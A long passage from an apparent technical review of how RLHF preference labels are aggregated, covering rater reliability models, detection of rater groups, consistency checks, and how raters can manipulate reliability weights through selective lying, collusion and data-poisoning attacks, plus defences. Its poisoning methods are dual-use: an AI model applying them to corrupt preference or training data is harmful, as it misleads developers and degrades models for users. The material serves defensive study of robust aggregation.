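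In the hopping test described earlier, the weights split near zero into two groups. The researchers tried to recover the groups automatically in a larger crowd, where 110 raters favoured forward speed and 40 favoured height. They fitted bell curves to the weights and chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Two curves gave the best score. Running the spectral meta-learner again within each recovered group gave labels with about 1% error for the smaller group and 0% for the larger.

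Once the robot had learned to satisfy both groups, BIC favored a single group, so a developer who looked for groups only at that stage would wrongly conclude that all 150 raters had the same goal.

The clustering used only the weights from the leading eigenvector, so it could group guessers with dissenters in a crowd that contained both. Checking the correlations inside the cluster would reveal this, because only the dissenters would agree with each other.

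All the raters were simulated, and each had to label every comparison. Real data are much sparser. MultiPref's raters have so few comparisons in common that most entries in their covariance matrix would be noise or missing. For such data, Parisi and colleagues suggest fitting a low-rank matrix directly.

Some methods find groups of raters but still assume a single right answer. The 2024 survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes one that clusters raters by the correlations between their answers, fits Dawid–Skene within each cluster, then combines the clusters' labels into one. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, 2014) presents a model that also infers groups of raters together with one set of true labels. These methods correct for raters who share mistakes, but they still have to pick one winner when a comparison is contested.

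### More than one right answer

In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) allow a question to have several reasonable answers. They assume that reliable raters agree with many others on most questions, and that the answers to a clear question form a few tight groups. If rater i has reliability λ_i and question k has clarity μ_k, the group rater i joins on question k should have a size of about λ_i × μ_k.

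Tian and Zhu's model infers the number of groups from the data. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each new answer either joins an existing group, with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one. A constant controls how readily new groups form, and Tian and Zhu estimate it from how far apart the answers lie.

In a test of the model, 402 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each did nine tasks. Three tasks asked which of 12 images contained a certain object, four asked for a count of objects in an image, and two asked for the six most beautiful of 12 images. Even the easiest of the first three tasks produced distinct groups, because many people didn't count the view of space from the Moon as sky. On the beauty tasks, almost everyone gave a different answer and the model found hardly any groups. Differences of taste may therefore not divide people into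 a few camps.

Reliability carried over between tasks. In most cases, workers who scored highly on the sorting and beauty tasks gave more consistent counts than those who scored poorly. The five most reliable workers' combined counts were 65, 5, 8 and 26, against true values of 65, 5, 8 and 27. The averages across all 402 workers were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

Workers in a small school of thought still get lower reliability scores. The image with the true count of 65 showed human-shaped drawings, and some workers answered zero, presumably because they didn't count drawings as humans. The model always rated those who answered 65 as more reliable, because their group was larger. Tian and Zhu treat this as an advantage, since 65 was the intended answer. On a question of taste, the same rule would penalize people for holding a minority view.

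The clarity score doesn't separate taste from difficulty either. Counting 27 partly hidden apples, a task with a right answer, scored slightly lower than both beauty tasks and had the lowest score overall. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* that both subjectivity and difficulty make answers vary, but existing quality-control methods considered only difficulty.

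The approach is also hard to apply to pairwise comparisons. A single comparison has two possible answers, so it can reveal at most two groups. Tian and Zhu recommend combining several questions into one when each has few options. Combining ten comparisons would give 1,024 possible answers, but the same people would have to judge all ten, and few preference datasets have that much overlap between raters.

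### How many groups are there?

Another approach fits a separate reward r_g for each group g. If α_g is the group's share of the labels, the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_g α_g σ(r_g(A) − r_g(B)).

EM can fit this mixture by alternately estimating which group each label came from and what each group prefers. But if nobody knows which labels came from the same person, pairwise comparisons can't determine the groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four outputs and two groups of equal size:

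| | First group's ranking | Second group's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Case 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both cases, half of the raters prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and all of them prefer both A and B to either C or D. The cases differ only in whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no single comparison can show that.

Rankings of three outputs don't help, because none includes all four outputs. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, identifying k groups requires rankings of at least 2k outputs, so two groups need rankings of at least four. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports the same limit, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes that pairwise choices alone can't identify types of rater. When Li, Wang and their colleagues simulated three or four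 groups, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons sorted the data into groups no better than chance.

Rater identifiers can get around this limit, because the impossibility result covers data that doesn't link choices or rankings made by the same person. If one person judges both A against B and C against D, their two answers together help distinguish sincere disagreement from error. A record of each person's choices can therefore provide some of the information that a longer ranking would.

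Even with identifiers, a developer may have to choose the number of groups, as Li and colleagues do. A criterion such as BIC can guide the choice, but similar groups are hard to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a mixture of Bradley–Terry models on simulated data with known components. The mixture recovered the components in most settings, but failed when there were many components with highly correlated scores, or when noise dominated. Human preference data could easily have both problems, since people with different values still agree about many answers.

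### Asking the same rater twice

Asking a rater to repeat a comparison gives more direct evidence. A careful dissenter who slips 10% of the time gives the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A careless rater who is accurate 58% of the time does so only 51% of the time. About 30 repeated comparisons per rater would usually be enough to tell them apart.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that asking raters to repeat a comparison can help distinguish differences in preference between raters from inconsistency within each rater. Suppose 66% of the labels favour A. Every rater might choose A with a probability of 66%, or 70% of raters might prefer A and 30% prefer B, with everyone choosing the option they don't prefer 10% of the time. Two different raters disagree 45% of the time in both cases, but the same rater's two answers differ 45% of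 the time in the first case and only 18% in the second.

The gap between these rates measures how much raters differ in a lasting way:

D_different − D_same = τ/2,

where D_different is how often two raters disagree and D_same is how often one rater's two answers differ. To define τ, write A as +1 and B as −1, and let m be the average answer that a rater would give over many repeats. Then τ is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same chance of choosing A, and 1 if they split evenly into two camps that never waver.

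The identity follows from multiplying pairs of answers. The product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the disagreement rate is (1 − average product)/2. For one rater's two answers, the average product is m². For two different raters, it is the square of the overall average of m. Subtracting the same-rater disagreement rate from the different-rater rate leaves half the variance of m. In the second case above, the gap is 0.27, so τ is 0.54.

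This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's underlying preference. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, making a careless choice look like a firm preference. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving time between the two questions. They should also swap the order of the outputs, because this reverses every choice of a rater who always picks the first output and would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

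Letting raters abstain can distinguish a slip from having no preference. Repeating a comparison can't, because a rater with no preference may also answer differently each time. Saravanan and colleagues combine evidence from repeats and abstentions in a simple rule. If many raters abstain, the developer should ask for more information. Otherwise, the developer should personalize when τ is large and treat the disagreement as noise when τ is small.

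The reported tests of the rule used only synthetic data built to match the theory behind it. Each comparison had 512 ordinary labels, plus up to 64 pairs of repeated answers and 64 labels with an option to abstain. With all three sources, the rule reliably chose the right action, while ordinary labels alone did little better than chance.

Preference datasets have far fewer than 512 labels per comparison. A developer could instead average both disagreement rates over a few hundred comparisons. That would show how much of the disagreement is lasting, but not which comparisons it comes from.

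### Other tests of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four measures of whether a rater's answers reflect a real preference:

- Temporal consistency: does the rater judge the same item similarly at different times?
- Framing consistency: does the judgement survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- Order consistency: does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

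They applied the first two tests to existing ratings. The temporal test produced the 44 inconsistent cases described earlier. For the framing test, they compared 100 raters' harm scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, both prompts asked for the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of the 281 pairs of scores for them differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt should have scored as more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases the rater scored it well below the other.

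Seven pairs of prompts are a small sample, and the raters scored single items instead of comparing two. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

A rater who misreads "helpful" the same way every time can pass every consistency test and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend other checks, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria. τ has the same limit, because a lasting difference in how people read the instructions would be counted as persistent disagreement.

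Other mistakes might last for a whole session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain, for example from distressing material, could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a share f of labels comes from raters in this state, and that state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Adding more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove it. Repeating a question within the session might not reveal the shift, because the rater would be in the same state both times.

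Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe signs to look for in preference data, such as choices that drift during a session or change for many raters at once after a change in working conditions. Checking for these requires timestamps and, for changes within a session, rater identifiers. The audit they set out in detail examines language models instead. It gives each model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measures features such as how early the answer offers validation. This could detect the predicted style but couldn't show that raters' distress had caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested any part of the proposal on data. Their values for f and δ are illustrative, and the pilot study is only planned.

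### Questions with known answers

Data collectors can mix in gold questions, to which they already know the answers. A rater's accuracy on these doesn't depend on how many other raters share their taste. In the example of seven against three, all ten raters would score about 90%, so weights based on gold questions would leave the smaller group with its 30% share.

Gold questions can also help estimate how often a rater sincerely dissents. Let a be the rater's accuracy on gold questions and p the share of ordinary comparisons on which they match the inferred label. If they dissent on a share c of comparisons and slip equally often on every kind of question, then p = a − (2a − 1)c, which gives

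c = (a − p)/(2a − 1).

With a = 0.9 and p = 0.58, this gives c = 0.4, the correct value.

But people may slip more on ordinary comparisons than on gold questions, which tend to have obvious answers. Suppose a rater gets 90% of the gold questions right, slips on 20% of the ordinary comparisons, and never dissents. They would match the inferred label 80% of the time, and the formula would put their dissent rate at 12.5% instead of zero. Very easy questions also do little to separate better raters from worse ones, as Parisi and colleagues note about items on which everyone agrees. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings even from people who had passed attention checks.

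The table shows what each check would find if 40% of comparisons were contested. The careless rater makes mistakes at the same rate on every question, and the last rater misreads an instruction that affects 40% of comparisons.

| Rater | Matches the inferred label | Repeats their choice when the order changes | Accuracy on gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, larger group | 90% | 82% | 90% |
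| Careful, smaller group | 58% | 82% | 90% |
| Careless | 58% | 51% | 58% |
| Always picks the first output | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Careful, but misreads an instruction | 58% | 82% | 58% to 90% |

The last rater's accuracy on gold questions is 90% if none of them involves the misread instruction, and 58% if they involve it as often as ordinary comparisons do. Gold questions can therefore catch a consistent mistake only if the collector thought to test for it.

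On matters of taste, a high score on gold questions shows only that the rater was probably paying attention. Tian and Zhu's results suggest that raters who are careful on one task tend to be careful on others, but counting apples accurately doesn't make someone a better judge of which photograph is beautiful.

### What to do with separate groups

A developer who has separated the groups can fit a separate reward to each. Dawid–Skene is then safer within a group, because its members are closer to sharing one latent label. In the example, all ten raters would have an accuracy of 0.9 against their own group's labels. Li and colleagues implement separate rewards by giving each group its own adapter, a small set of parameters added to a shared language model.

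Separate rewards let a developer offer different behaviour to different users, but the developer must then find out which group each new user resembles. The smaller group's reward is also learned from less data. If each comparison gets four labels, a group with 30% of the raters supplies only 1.2 of them on average.

If one model has to serve everyone, the developer can combine the rewards using openly chosen weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Chhan and colleagues suggest that people could set these weights themselves, but leave open how best to use the groups. A developer could base the weights on each group's share of the raters or on its estimated share of the people who will use the model.

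The developer also needs to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before adding them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a group that chooses one output over another 90% of the time has a score difference of 2.20 between the two. If its members had the same preference but made more mistakes, so that they chose that output only 70% of the time, the difference would be 0.85. The group would then have less influence on the combined reward even though its assigned weight had not changed. Dividing each reward by its typical spread would correct for this, but it would also assume that both groups care equally strongly, which comparisons can't establish.

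## How can raters who understand the estimator manipulate it?

So far, we have assumed that raters report what they believe, even when they are careless or hold unusual views. A rater who knows that weight depends on agreement can instead choose answers that raise their weight, then use that weight to get a false label accepted. Some might do this to sabotage a model or steer its behaviour, and others to keep their job or keep their views from being ignored.

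### Random answers and constant opposition

The simplest kinds of sabotage don't work well against Dawid–Skene. The model gives a rater who answers at random a weight of about zero, and it reverses the votes of a rater who always reports the opposite of their view.

*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulated a pool of 40 ordinary raters with an average accuracy of 60%, five experts averaging 85%, and up to 40 adversaries averaging 15%. Its version of EM stayed accurate until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool. A simpler vote, which weights each rater by how often they have agreed with the consensus, became less accurate than an unweighted majority vote at about 30% adversaries. Those weights are never negative, so an adversary's wrong votes still count towards the wrong answer. Part of EM's advantage may come from extra votes, because it could collect more when its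 confidence was low and use the experts as a last resort.

### Earning weight and spending it

A rater who lies only occasionally is harder to stop. Dawid–Skene gives each rater one set of error rates for all comparisons, so a rater can raise their weight by answering easy comparisons honestly, then lie with that weight on any comparison they choose.

Suppose a rater of accuracy 0.9 reports the opposite of their view on a share f of comparisons. If the inferred labels are right, the rater matches them 90% of the time when honest and 10% when lying, so their estimated accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8f.

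| Share of answers falsified | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight | Share of honest weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.89 | 2.11 | 96% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

A rater who is normally right 90% of the time and falsifies 5% of their answers keeps 83% of their weight. On the falsified comparisons, their vote is wrong 90% of the time and should have a weight of −2.20, but the model gives it +1.82. The model therefore multiplies the odds on the rater's answer by about 6 when it should divide them by 9.

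A dishonest rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.86 can have enough weight to decide a label. If two other raters with accuracies of 0.7 judge the same comparison, their combined weight is 1.69, so the dishonest rater outvotes them. The false answer then becomes the inferred label, which raises EM's estimate of the dishonest rater's accuracy and lowers its estimates for the other two. The figure of 0.86 assumes that the lies fail to change the labels, so a rater whose lies succeed gets a higher estimate.

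As with the sincere minority, neither a full confusion matrix nor more comparisons would solve this. The problem is that the estimator assumes a rater's accuracy is constant. That assumption can also fail when everyone is honest, as in the earlier example of common and rare items from *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. Gao and Zhou expect a majority vote to handle such failures better because it isn't derived from a particular model of raters.

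The methods that estimate reliability for language-model training have the same weakness. In RE-PO, when the language model gives both outputs a 50% chance, a label from a rater with η = 0.86 has 90% as much effect as one from a rater with η = 0.9. RGPO, from Huang and colleagues, bases its loss weights on average accuracy instead of log-odds. With two possible answers, the dishonest rater would keep 96% of their reliability score.

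### Raters who coordinate

Raters who coordinate their answers can receive high accuracy estimates without reading the outputs, because the model infers accuracy from agreement beyond chance.

For example, suppose seven honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and three colluders all give the same answer on every comparison, chosen by a coin toss. With ties broken at random, the majority vote of all ten matches the colluders on 75% of comparisons but matches any one honest rater on only 67%, because three identical votes often decide a close vote. EM therefore starts by giving the colluders more weight. After another round, it estimates their accuracy at 84% and the honest raters' at 60%. The estimates end up at 100% for the colluders and 50% for the honest raters, and the inferred labels match the coin tosses.

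A better fitting procedure wouldn't prevent this, because the coin tosses fit the votes better than the right answers do. On average, the votes on each comparison are about three times as probable with the coin tosses as the latent labels. If the right answers were the latent labels, the colluders would be guessing independently under the model, and their perfect agreement would be very unlikely.

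More accurate honest raters would prevent this. If all seven honest raters were right 90% of the time, the colluders would match the initial majority on only 54% of comparisons, and EM would soon give them almost no weight. Collusion is therefore most dangerous when honest raters often disagree, as they do in preference data.

In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) ran a similar test on four sets of real labels, from tasks that involved judging whether one text implies another, ordering events in time, choosing a word's meaning and judging sentiment. They added simulated raters who labelled every item, until these raters supplied half of all labels. Dawid–Skene and GLAD, which also models item difficulty, stayed accurate when the added raters answered at random independently, but both lost much of their accuracy on every dataset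 when the added raters all gave the same random answer. Majority vote did too.

Their remedy was to divide each label's weight by the estimated probability that the rater would label that item. This reduced the influence of the colluders, who labelled everything, and consistently improved accuracy. But it wouldn't single out colluders who labelled no more items than other raters.

The correction can also reduce accuracy when there are no colluders. In simulations, it made a majority vote less accurate unless the raters who labelled the most items were the less accurate ones. On the real data without added raters, it improved Dawid–Skene by up to 4.1 percentage points on text implication with two labels per item, where prolific raters tended to be less accurate. It gave no clear benefit on word meanings or sentiment, where prolific raters did not tend to be less accurate. Ueda and colleagues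 point out that a developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because that requires knowing the right answers.

### Reporting the expected majority view

Raters can gain from misreporting without being malicious. In the earlier example of seven raters against three, the groups disagreed on 40% of comparisons, and each rater in the smaller group, answering honestly, had an estimated accuracy of 0.58 and a weight of 0.32. A rater who instead always reported the view they expected from the larger group would have an estimated accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20, if they predicted that view correctly. They would regain their influence on uncontested comparisons, where their judgement is as good as anyone's, but would no longer be voting for what they want on contested ones.

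A rater can do better with a mixed strategy. Suppose they report their own preference only on the comparisons they care about most, which make up 5% of the total, and give the expected majority view on the other contested ones. Their estimated accuracy is then 0.86 and their weight is 1.82, more than five times their weight when they reported honestly.

This would rarely change a label if all ten raters voted on every comparison, because seven well-weighted votes outweigh three. It matters more when three raters chosen at random judge each comparison. If two of them belong to the smaller group, their combined weight on the issues they care about most is 3.63, enough to outvote a third rater from the larger group, whose weight is 2.20. Their combined weight was 0.65 when they answered honestly.

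They give up little by using this strategy, since their honest votes on contested comparisons had almost no effect. But it damages the data for everyone else. If the whole smaller group did this, the votes would show disagreement on about 5% of comparisons instead of 40%, and a developer looking for groups with different values would find much less evidence of them.

Raters may also have financial reasons to conform. The vendor for HelpSteer2 removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, so a rater who knew this could protect their job by hiding unusual opinions.

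### Planned attacks on Dawid–Skene

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, treated the attack as an optimization problem for tasks with two possible answers. Their attacker controls a few raters and chooses their labels to maximize

(number of inferred labels changed) + λ × (sum of α + β over the attacker's raters),

where α and β are the accuracies that Dawid–Skene assigns to each rater for the two latent labels, and λ sets their importance relative to the number of labels changed. The attacker knows the aggregation method and sees every label from the normal raters. This is a worst case, since a real rater would seldom have access to everyone else's answers.

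The researchers added simulated attackers to three sets of real labels. Raters had judged whether a smile in a photograph was genuine, whether two descriptions referred to the same product, and whether a tweet was positive about a company. The attackers made up 3% to 27% of raters, and each labelled as many items as the average normal rater. At 27%, the attack changed nearly half of the inferred labels on the smile task. Attackers who answered at random or always opposed the inferred label had little effect.

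Two attackers changed more than 10% of the smile labels when each labelled 250 items, slightly fewer than the average normal rater labelled. Even the largest group of attackers changed no more than about 2% of the tweet labels. Each tweet had 20 normal labels, compared with about eight per smile and three per product pair. The number of labels per item doesn't fully explain the difference, because the attack worked better on the smiles than on the product pairs, which had fewer labels each.

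Dawid–Skene rated the attackers highly compared with the normal raters. When the attackers saw normal labels for only part of each dataset, the attack still did better than random answers or constant opposition, and its effect grew as they saw more of the labels.

These figures count every changed label, including any that the attack happened to correct. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead measured accuracy against known answers, comparing eight aggregation methods on the same product and tweet datasets. When simulated attackers always answered wrongly, Dawid–Skene was among the most robust methods, but the accuracy of methods like it collapsed once attackers made up 40% to 50% of the raters.

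The ranking changed when attackers answered falsely on a chosen set of items (20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets) and truthfully on the rest. Dawid–Skene and a Bayesian relative of it were then among the most vulnerable methods on the chosen items. Their accuracy across the whole dataset stayed high because the attackers' true answers helped on the other items, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss the attack.

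These attackers didn't need to see anyone else's labels or know which method the developer used. They did need to know the right answers, since the simulation made them perfectly accurate outside the chosen set. When the chosen set became large enough, Dawid–Skene's accuracy recovered because the attackers' wrong answers lowered their weight faster than their correct answers raised it, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic.

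Every aggregation method lost accuracy quickly against attackers who knew how it worked and knew all the labels. A neural network that did not explicitly estimate rater reliability was the most robust overall.

### When the attacker doesn't know the method

An attacker may know that a developer weights raters but not know the exact formula. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had attackers plan their labels against one aggregation method, then tested the same labels on eight methods. The attackers could choose which items to label and could see the normal raters' labels.

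Attacks planned against Dawid–Skene, or against a simpler version with one accuracy per rater, also worked on many other methods. The table shows the average share of correct labels that these attacks made wrong. Each dataset had five attackers, but each attacker labelled half of the items, so their share of the labels was usually much larger than their share of the raters.

| Task | Attackers' share of raters | Attackers' share of labels | Correct labels made wrong |
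|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering events in time | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 3% | 20% | 41% |
| Judging sentiment | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Matching products | 3% | 45% | 55% |

The attackers' share of the labels predicts the damage better than their number does. The product-matching task had the lowest share of attackers but the most damage, because each attacker gave about 4,200 labels while the average normal rater gave 142. A developer could prevent this by limiting how many labels one person may give.

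Attacks planned against a weighted or unweighted majority vote transferred poorly to Dawid–Skene. They changed at most 1% of its correct labels to incorrect ones on three of the datasets and about 4% to 6% on product matching.

Access to other raters' labels also mattered. When attackers could see and label only 30% of the items, they flipped less than 2% of the labels that a weighted majority vote would otherwise have gotten right on every dataset.

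Chen and colleagues also checked the attackers' accuracy on ten gold questions and report that the attackers appeared more reliable than normal raters on average. But the attackers scored higher on only two of the four datasets (0.87 against 0.80 on sentiment and 0.91 against 0.79 on products) and lower on the other two (0.75 against 0.84 and 0.74 against 0.84). Ten questions are too few to distinguish such scores for any one rater, since a rater who is right 80% of the time will often get only six correct or all ten.

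The attackers using Miao and colleagues' method scored much lower than normal raters on the gold questions, even though Dawid–Skene had rated them highly in the original study. Gold questions can therefore expose attackers that agreement between raters doesn't, but only if the attackers answer those questions falsely.

### Would this work on preference data?

All of these experiments used labelling tasks with a right answer. The closest work on preference data studies attacks on the comparisons, but does not estimate each rater's reliability from agreement. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such attacks are harder to plan than attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning, because a comparison is only a choice between two outputs and its effect on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict.

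*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that misleading RLHF by adding false comparisons may take a large number of them. It also points out that most defences for training on previously collected comparisons deal with random noise rather than deliberate attacks, and it proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels. With reliability weights, however, the number of false answers matters less than who gives them, because a trusted rater's false answer can outweigh correct answers from several others.

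The part-time adversaries in the tests of TriTrust-PBRL reversed labels at random rather than choosing which ones to falsify, so it remains uncertain how much a strategic rater could change a language model trained with RGPO or RE-PO.

Manipulation could do more or less damage in reward learning than in labelling tasks. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, close to the three per product pair, and its raters often disagree, so one highly weighted vote could decide many labels. But a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and honest labels on similar outputs may cancel out a few false ones. An attacker would probably do the most damage by targeting a subject that few other comparisons cover.

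### Detecting attackers from patterns of agreement

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) looks for raters whose agreement with others doesn't fit the Dawid–Skene model. With K possible answers, each rater's confusion matrix has K² entries. The agreement rate between two honest raters is a sum of products of these entries, weighted by the class frequencies, so the table of agreement rates between honest raters has rank at most K², ignoring the diagonal. With two answers, the rank is at most four, however many raters there are. Adversaries who coordinate add agreement that may not fit this pattern.

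The method estimates the low-rank part of the table and uses it to divide the raters into two clusters. Identifying the honest cluster requires outside information, either that most raters are honest or that a particular rater can be trusted. The method then combines the suspected adversaries' labels into a single vote and fits Dawid–Skene to that vote together with the remaining raters' labels.

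In simulations with 60 raters and three possible answers, adversaries gave the right answer on half the items and the same wrong answer on the other half. Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell quickly to about 50% as the number of adversaries grew, while the new method stayed accurate and identified nearly all the adversaries. The new method also did better than Dawid–Skene on most versions of six real datasets with simulated adversaries.

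The method did worse when adversaries made ordinary mistakes on most items and coordinated on only a few. In that case, it put all the raters in one cluster and didn't detect an attack. This is the most worrying case for reliability weights, because a rater who manipulates only a few items keeps most of their weight. The guarantees also assume that there are more than K² honest raters with independent errors, and that the adversaries haven't seen the honest raters' answers.

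A sincere minority can fail this test too, because the pattern of agreement doesn't depend on the raters' motives, as the earlier result on cartels showed. In the example of seven against three, the method could treat the smaller group as adversaries and reduce its three votes to one. With a trusted rater, the outcome would depend on which group that rater belonged to.

### Medians and influence-based removal

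A developer can limit the effect of extreme answers without looking for attackers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested two such defences for numerical answers, such as a rating of the emotion in a text from −100 to 100. They attacked methods other than Dawid–Skene that also give more weight to raters whose answers are close to the combined result. With 10% attackers, the average squared error on the emotion task rose to 93.69, a typical shift of about 10 points.

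The first defence sorts the answers to each item from lowest to highest, divides them into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. Attackers who all push in one direction tend to fall in the groups at one end, so they have little effect on the median. The defence weakens as the share of attackers grows. With 30% attackers, it still left a mean squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts.

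For pairwise comparisons, sorting the votes into groups and taking the median would nearly undo the weighting. Most votes for A and B would fall into groups that contain only one answer, so the median would usually be the answer that more raters chose, whatever their weights. With one vote in each group, the method is exactly a majority vote. This stops a rater from using extra weight but also loses the benefit of trusting careful raters more.

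The second defence measures how much the combined answers change when each rater is left out, then removes the raters with the most influence. It reduced the error more than the median did, but it requires the developer to know how many attackers there are. If the developer expects four attackers and there are none, it removes four honest raters.

Influence also isn't evidence of dishonesty. Leaving out a rater changes an average most when their answers are far from everyone else's, so a sincere dissenter looks influential. An excellent rater can also look influential because their large weight decides close cases. Removing either kind of rater can change the combined answers, as happened when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters.

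### How many raters must be honest?

Traganitis and Giannakis list three earlier methods that make no assumption about how adversaries behave, but all three require more than half of the raters to be honest. Without outside information, a method cannot identify which of two equally large groups is honest.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies a single question, with no record from which to estimate reliability. The honest raters are equally accurate, though their errors may be correlated in any way. Up to k adversaries know the right answer, see the honest raters' reports and can coordinate. If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, the best rule in the worst case is to discard the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. This holds if the share of adversaries is below a limit that depends on how informative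 the honest raters are.

The worst-case loss that adversaries add grows roughly in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share of the raters. That fraction is 0.125 at 10% adversaries and 0.75 at 30%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 50%. Hiring more raters reduces this loss only if it lowers the share of adversaries.

The rule also hides honest disagreement. If five raters split 4–1 and the developer allows for one adversary, discarding one vote from each side leaves three votes for the majority answer. A unanimous vote would give the same result, whether the dissenter lied or honestly preferred the other answer.

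Trusted judgements can reduce the need for an honest majority. Guo and Kong describe an earlier method by Steinhardt and colleagues for finding high-quality items when only a fraction of raters are reliable. The manager personally judges a small number of items, which doesn't grow however many raters there are. But on matters of taste, this would favour raters who share the manager's preferences.

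### Limiting what one rater can do

A developer can also reduce the damage without deciding who is dishonest. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that attacks did less harm when more raters labelled each item, but every extra label costs money. Assigning comparisons at random would stop attackers from choosing which ones to label, and limiting the number of labels per person would prevent a few raters from supplying a large share of the data. That limit would also leave less evidence about each rater, so the reliability estimates would be noisier.

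Another option is to cap the weights. If no rater can have a weight above 1.39, the value for an accuracy of 0.8, the dishonest rater in the earlier example can no longer outvote two raters of accuracy 0.7. The cap doesn't remove anyone or reduce a small group's weights. But it also limits the weight of an honest rater of accuracy 0.9, so on panels with one such rater and two of accuracy 0.7, the share of correct labels would fall from 90% to about 87%.

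## Can weights be set so that honest reporting pays?

Capping weights limits a dishonest rater's influence but doesn't give raters a reason to be honest. A truthful mechanism gives them one by setting weights or payments so that they do best by reporting what they believe. Such mechanisms work well when the developer later observes an outcome that the raters can't influence. Without one, the developer has to score raters against each other, and raters then do best by being honest only if their opinions are related in particular ways.

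### Scoring raters against an outcome

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust raters' weights over repeated rounds of RLHF, which might take place once a week. Each round has four steps:

1. Every rater sees the same comparisons and reports, for each one, a probability that the first output is better.
2. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the language model on it with DPO.
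3. Customers use the trained model, and their experience reveals which output in each comparison is preferable. The developer records this outcome as 1 for the first output and 0 for the second.
4. The developer updates the weights.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the update is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (report − outcome)²),

where α is a small constant. With α = 0.12, a rater who reports 0.9 on a single comparison loses 0.1% of their weight if the outcome is 1 and 9.7% if it is 0. All weights shrink over time, but the weighted average depends only on their relative sizes.

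Squared error makes honesty the best policy. If a rater believes that the first output has a probability b of winning and reports r, the squared error they expect is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The report r affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when r = b. A rater with b = 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. A lower weight also carries over into every later round, so a rater who wants the largest total weight should be honest from the start. Honesty would still be the best strategy if raters could only choose A or B, because choosing the output they think more likely to win gives the lower expected error.

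Other measures of error can reward exaggeration. Under absolute error, which is the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same rater expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) showed that truthful weighting is easy to design for squared error. It also proved that, for absolute error, no method is guaranteed to eventually match the best rater's average accuracy if raters act strategically.

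### How quickly the best rater gains influence

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the rater who turns out to be most accurate. With N raters, T rounds and α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), they prove that

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2).

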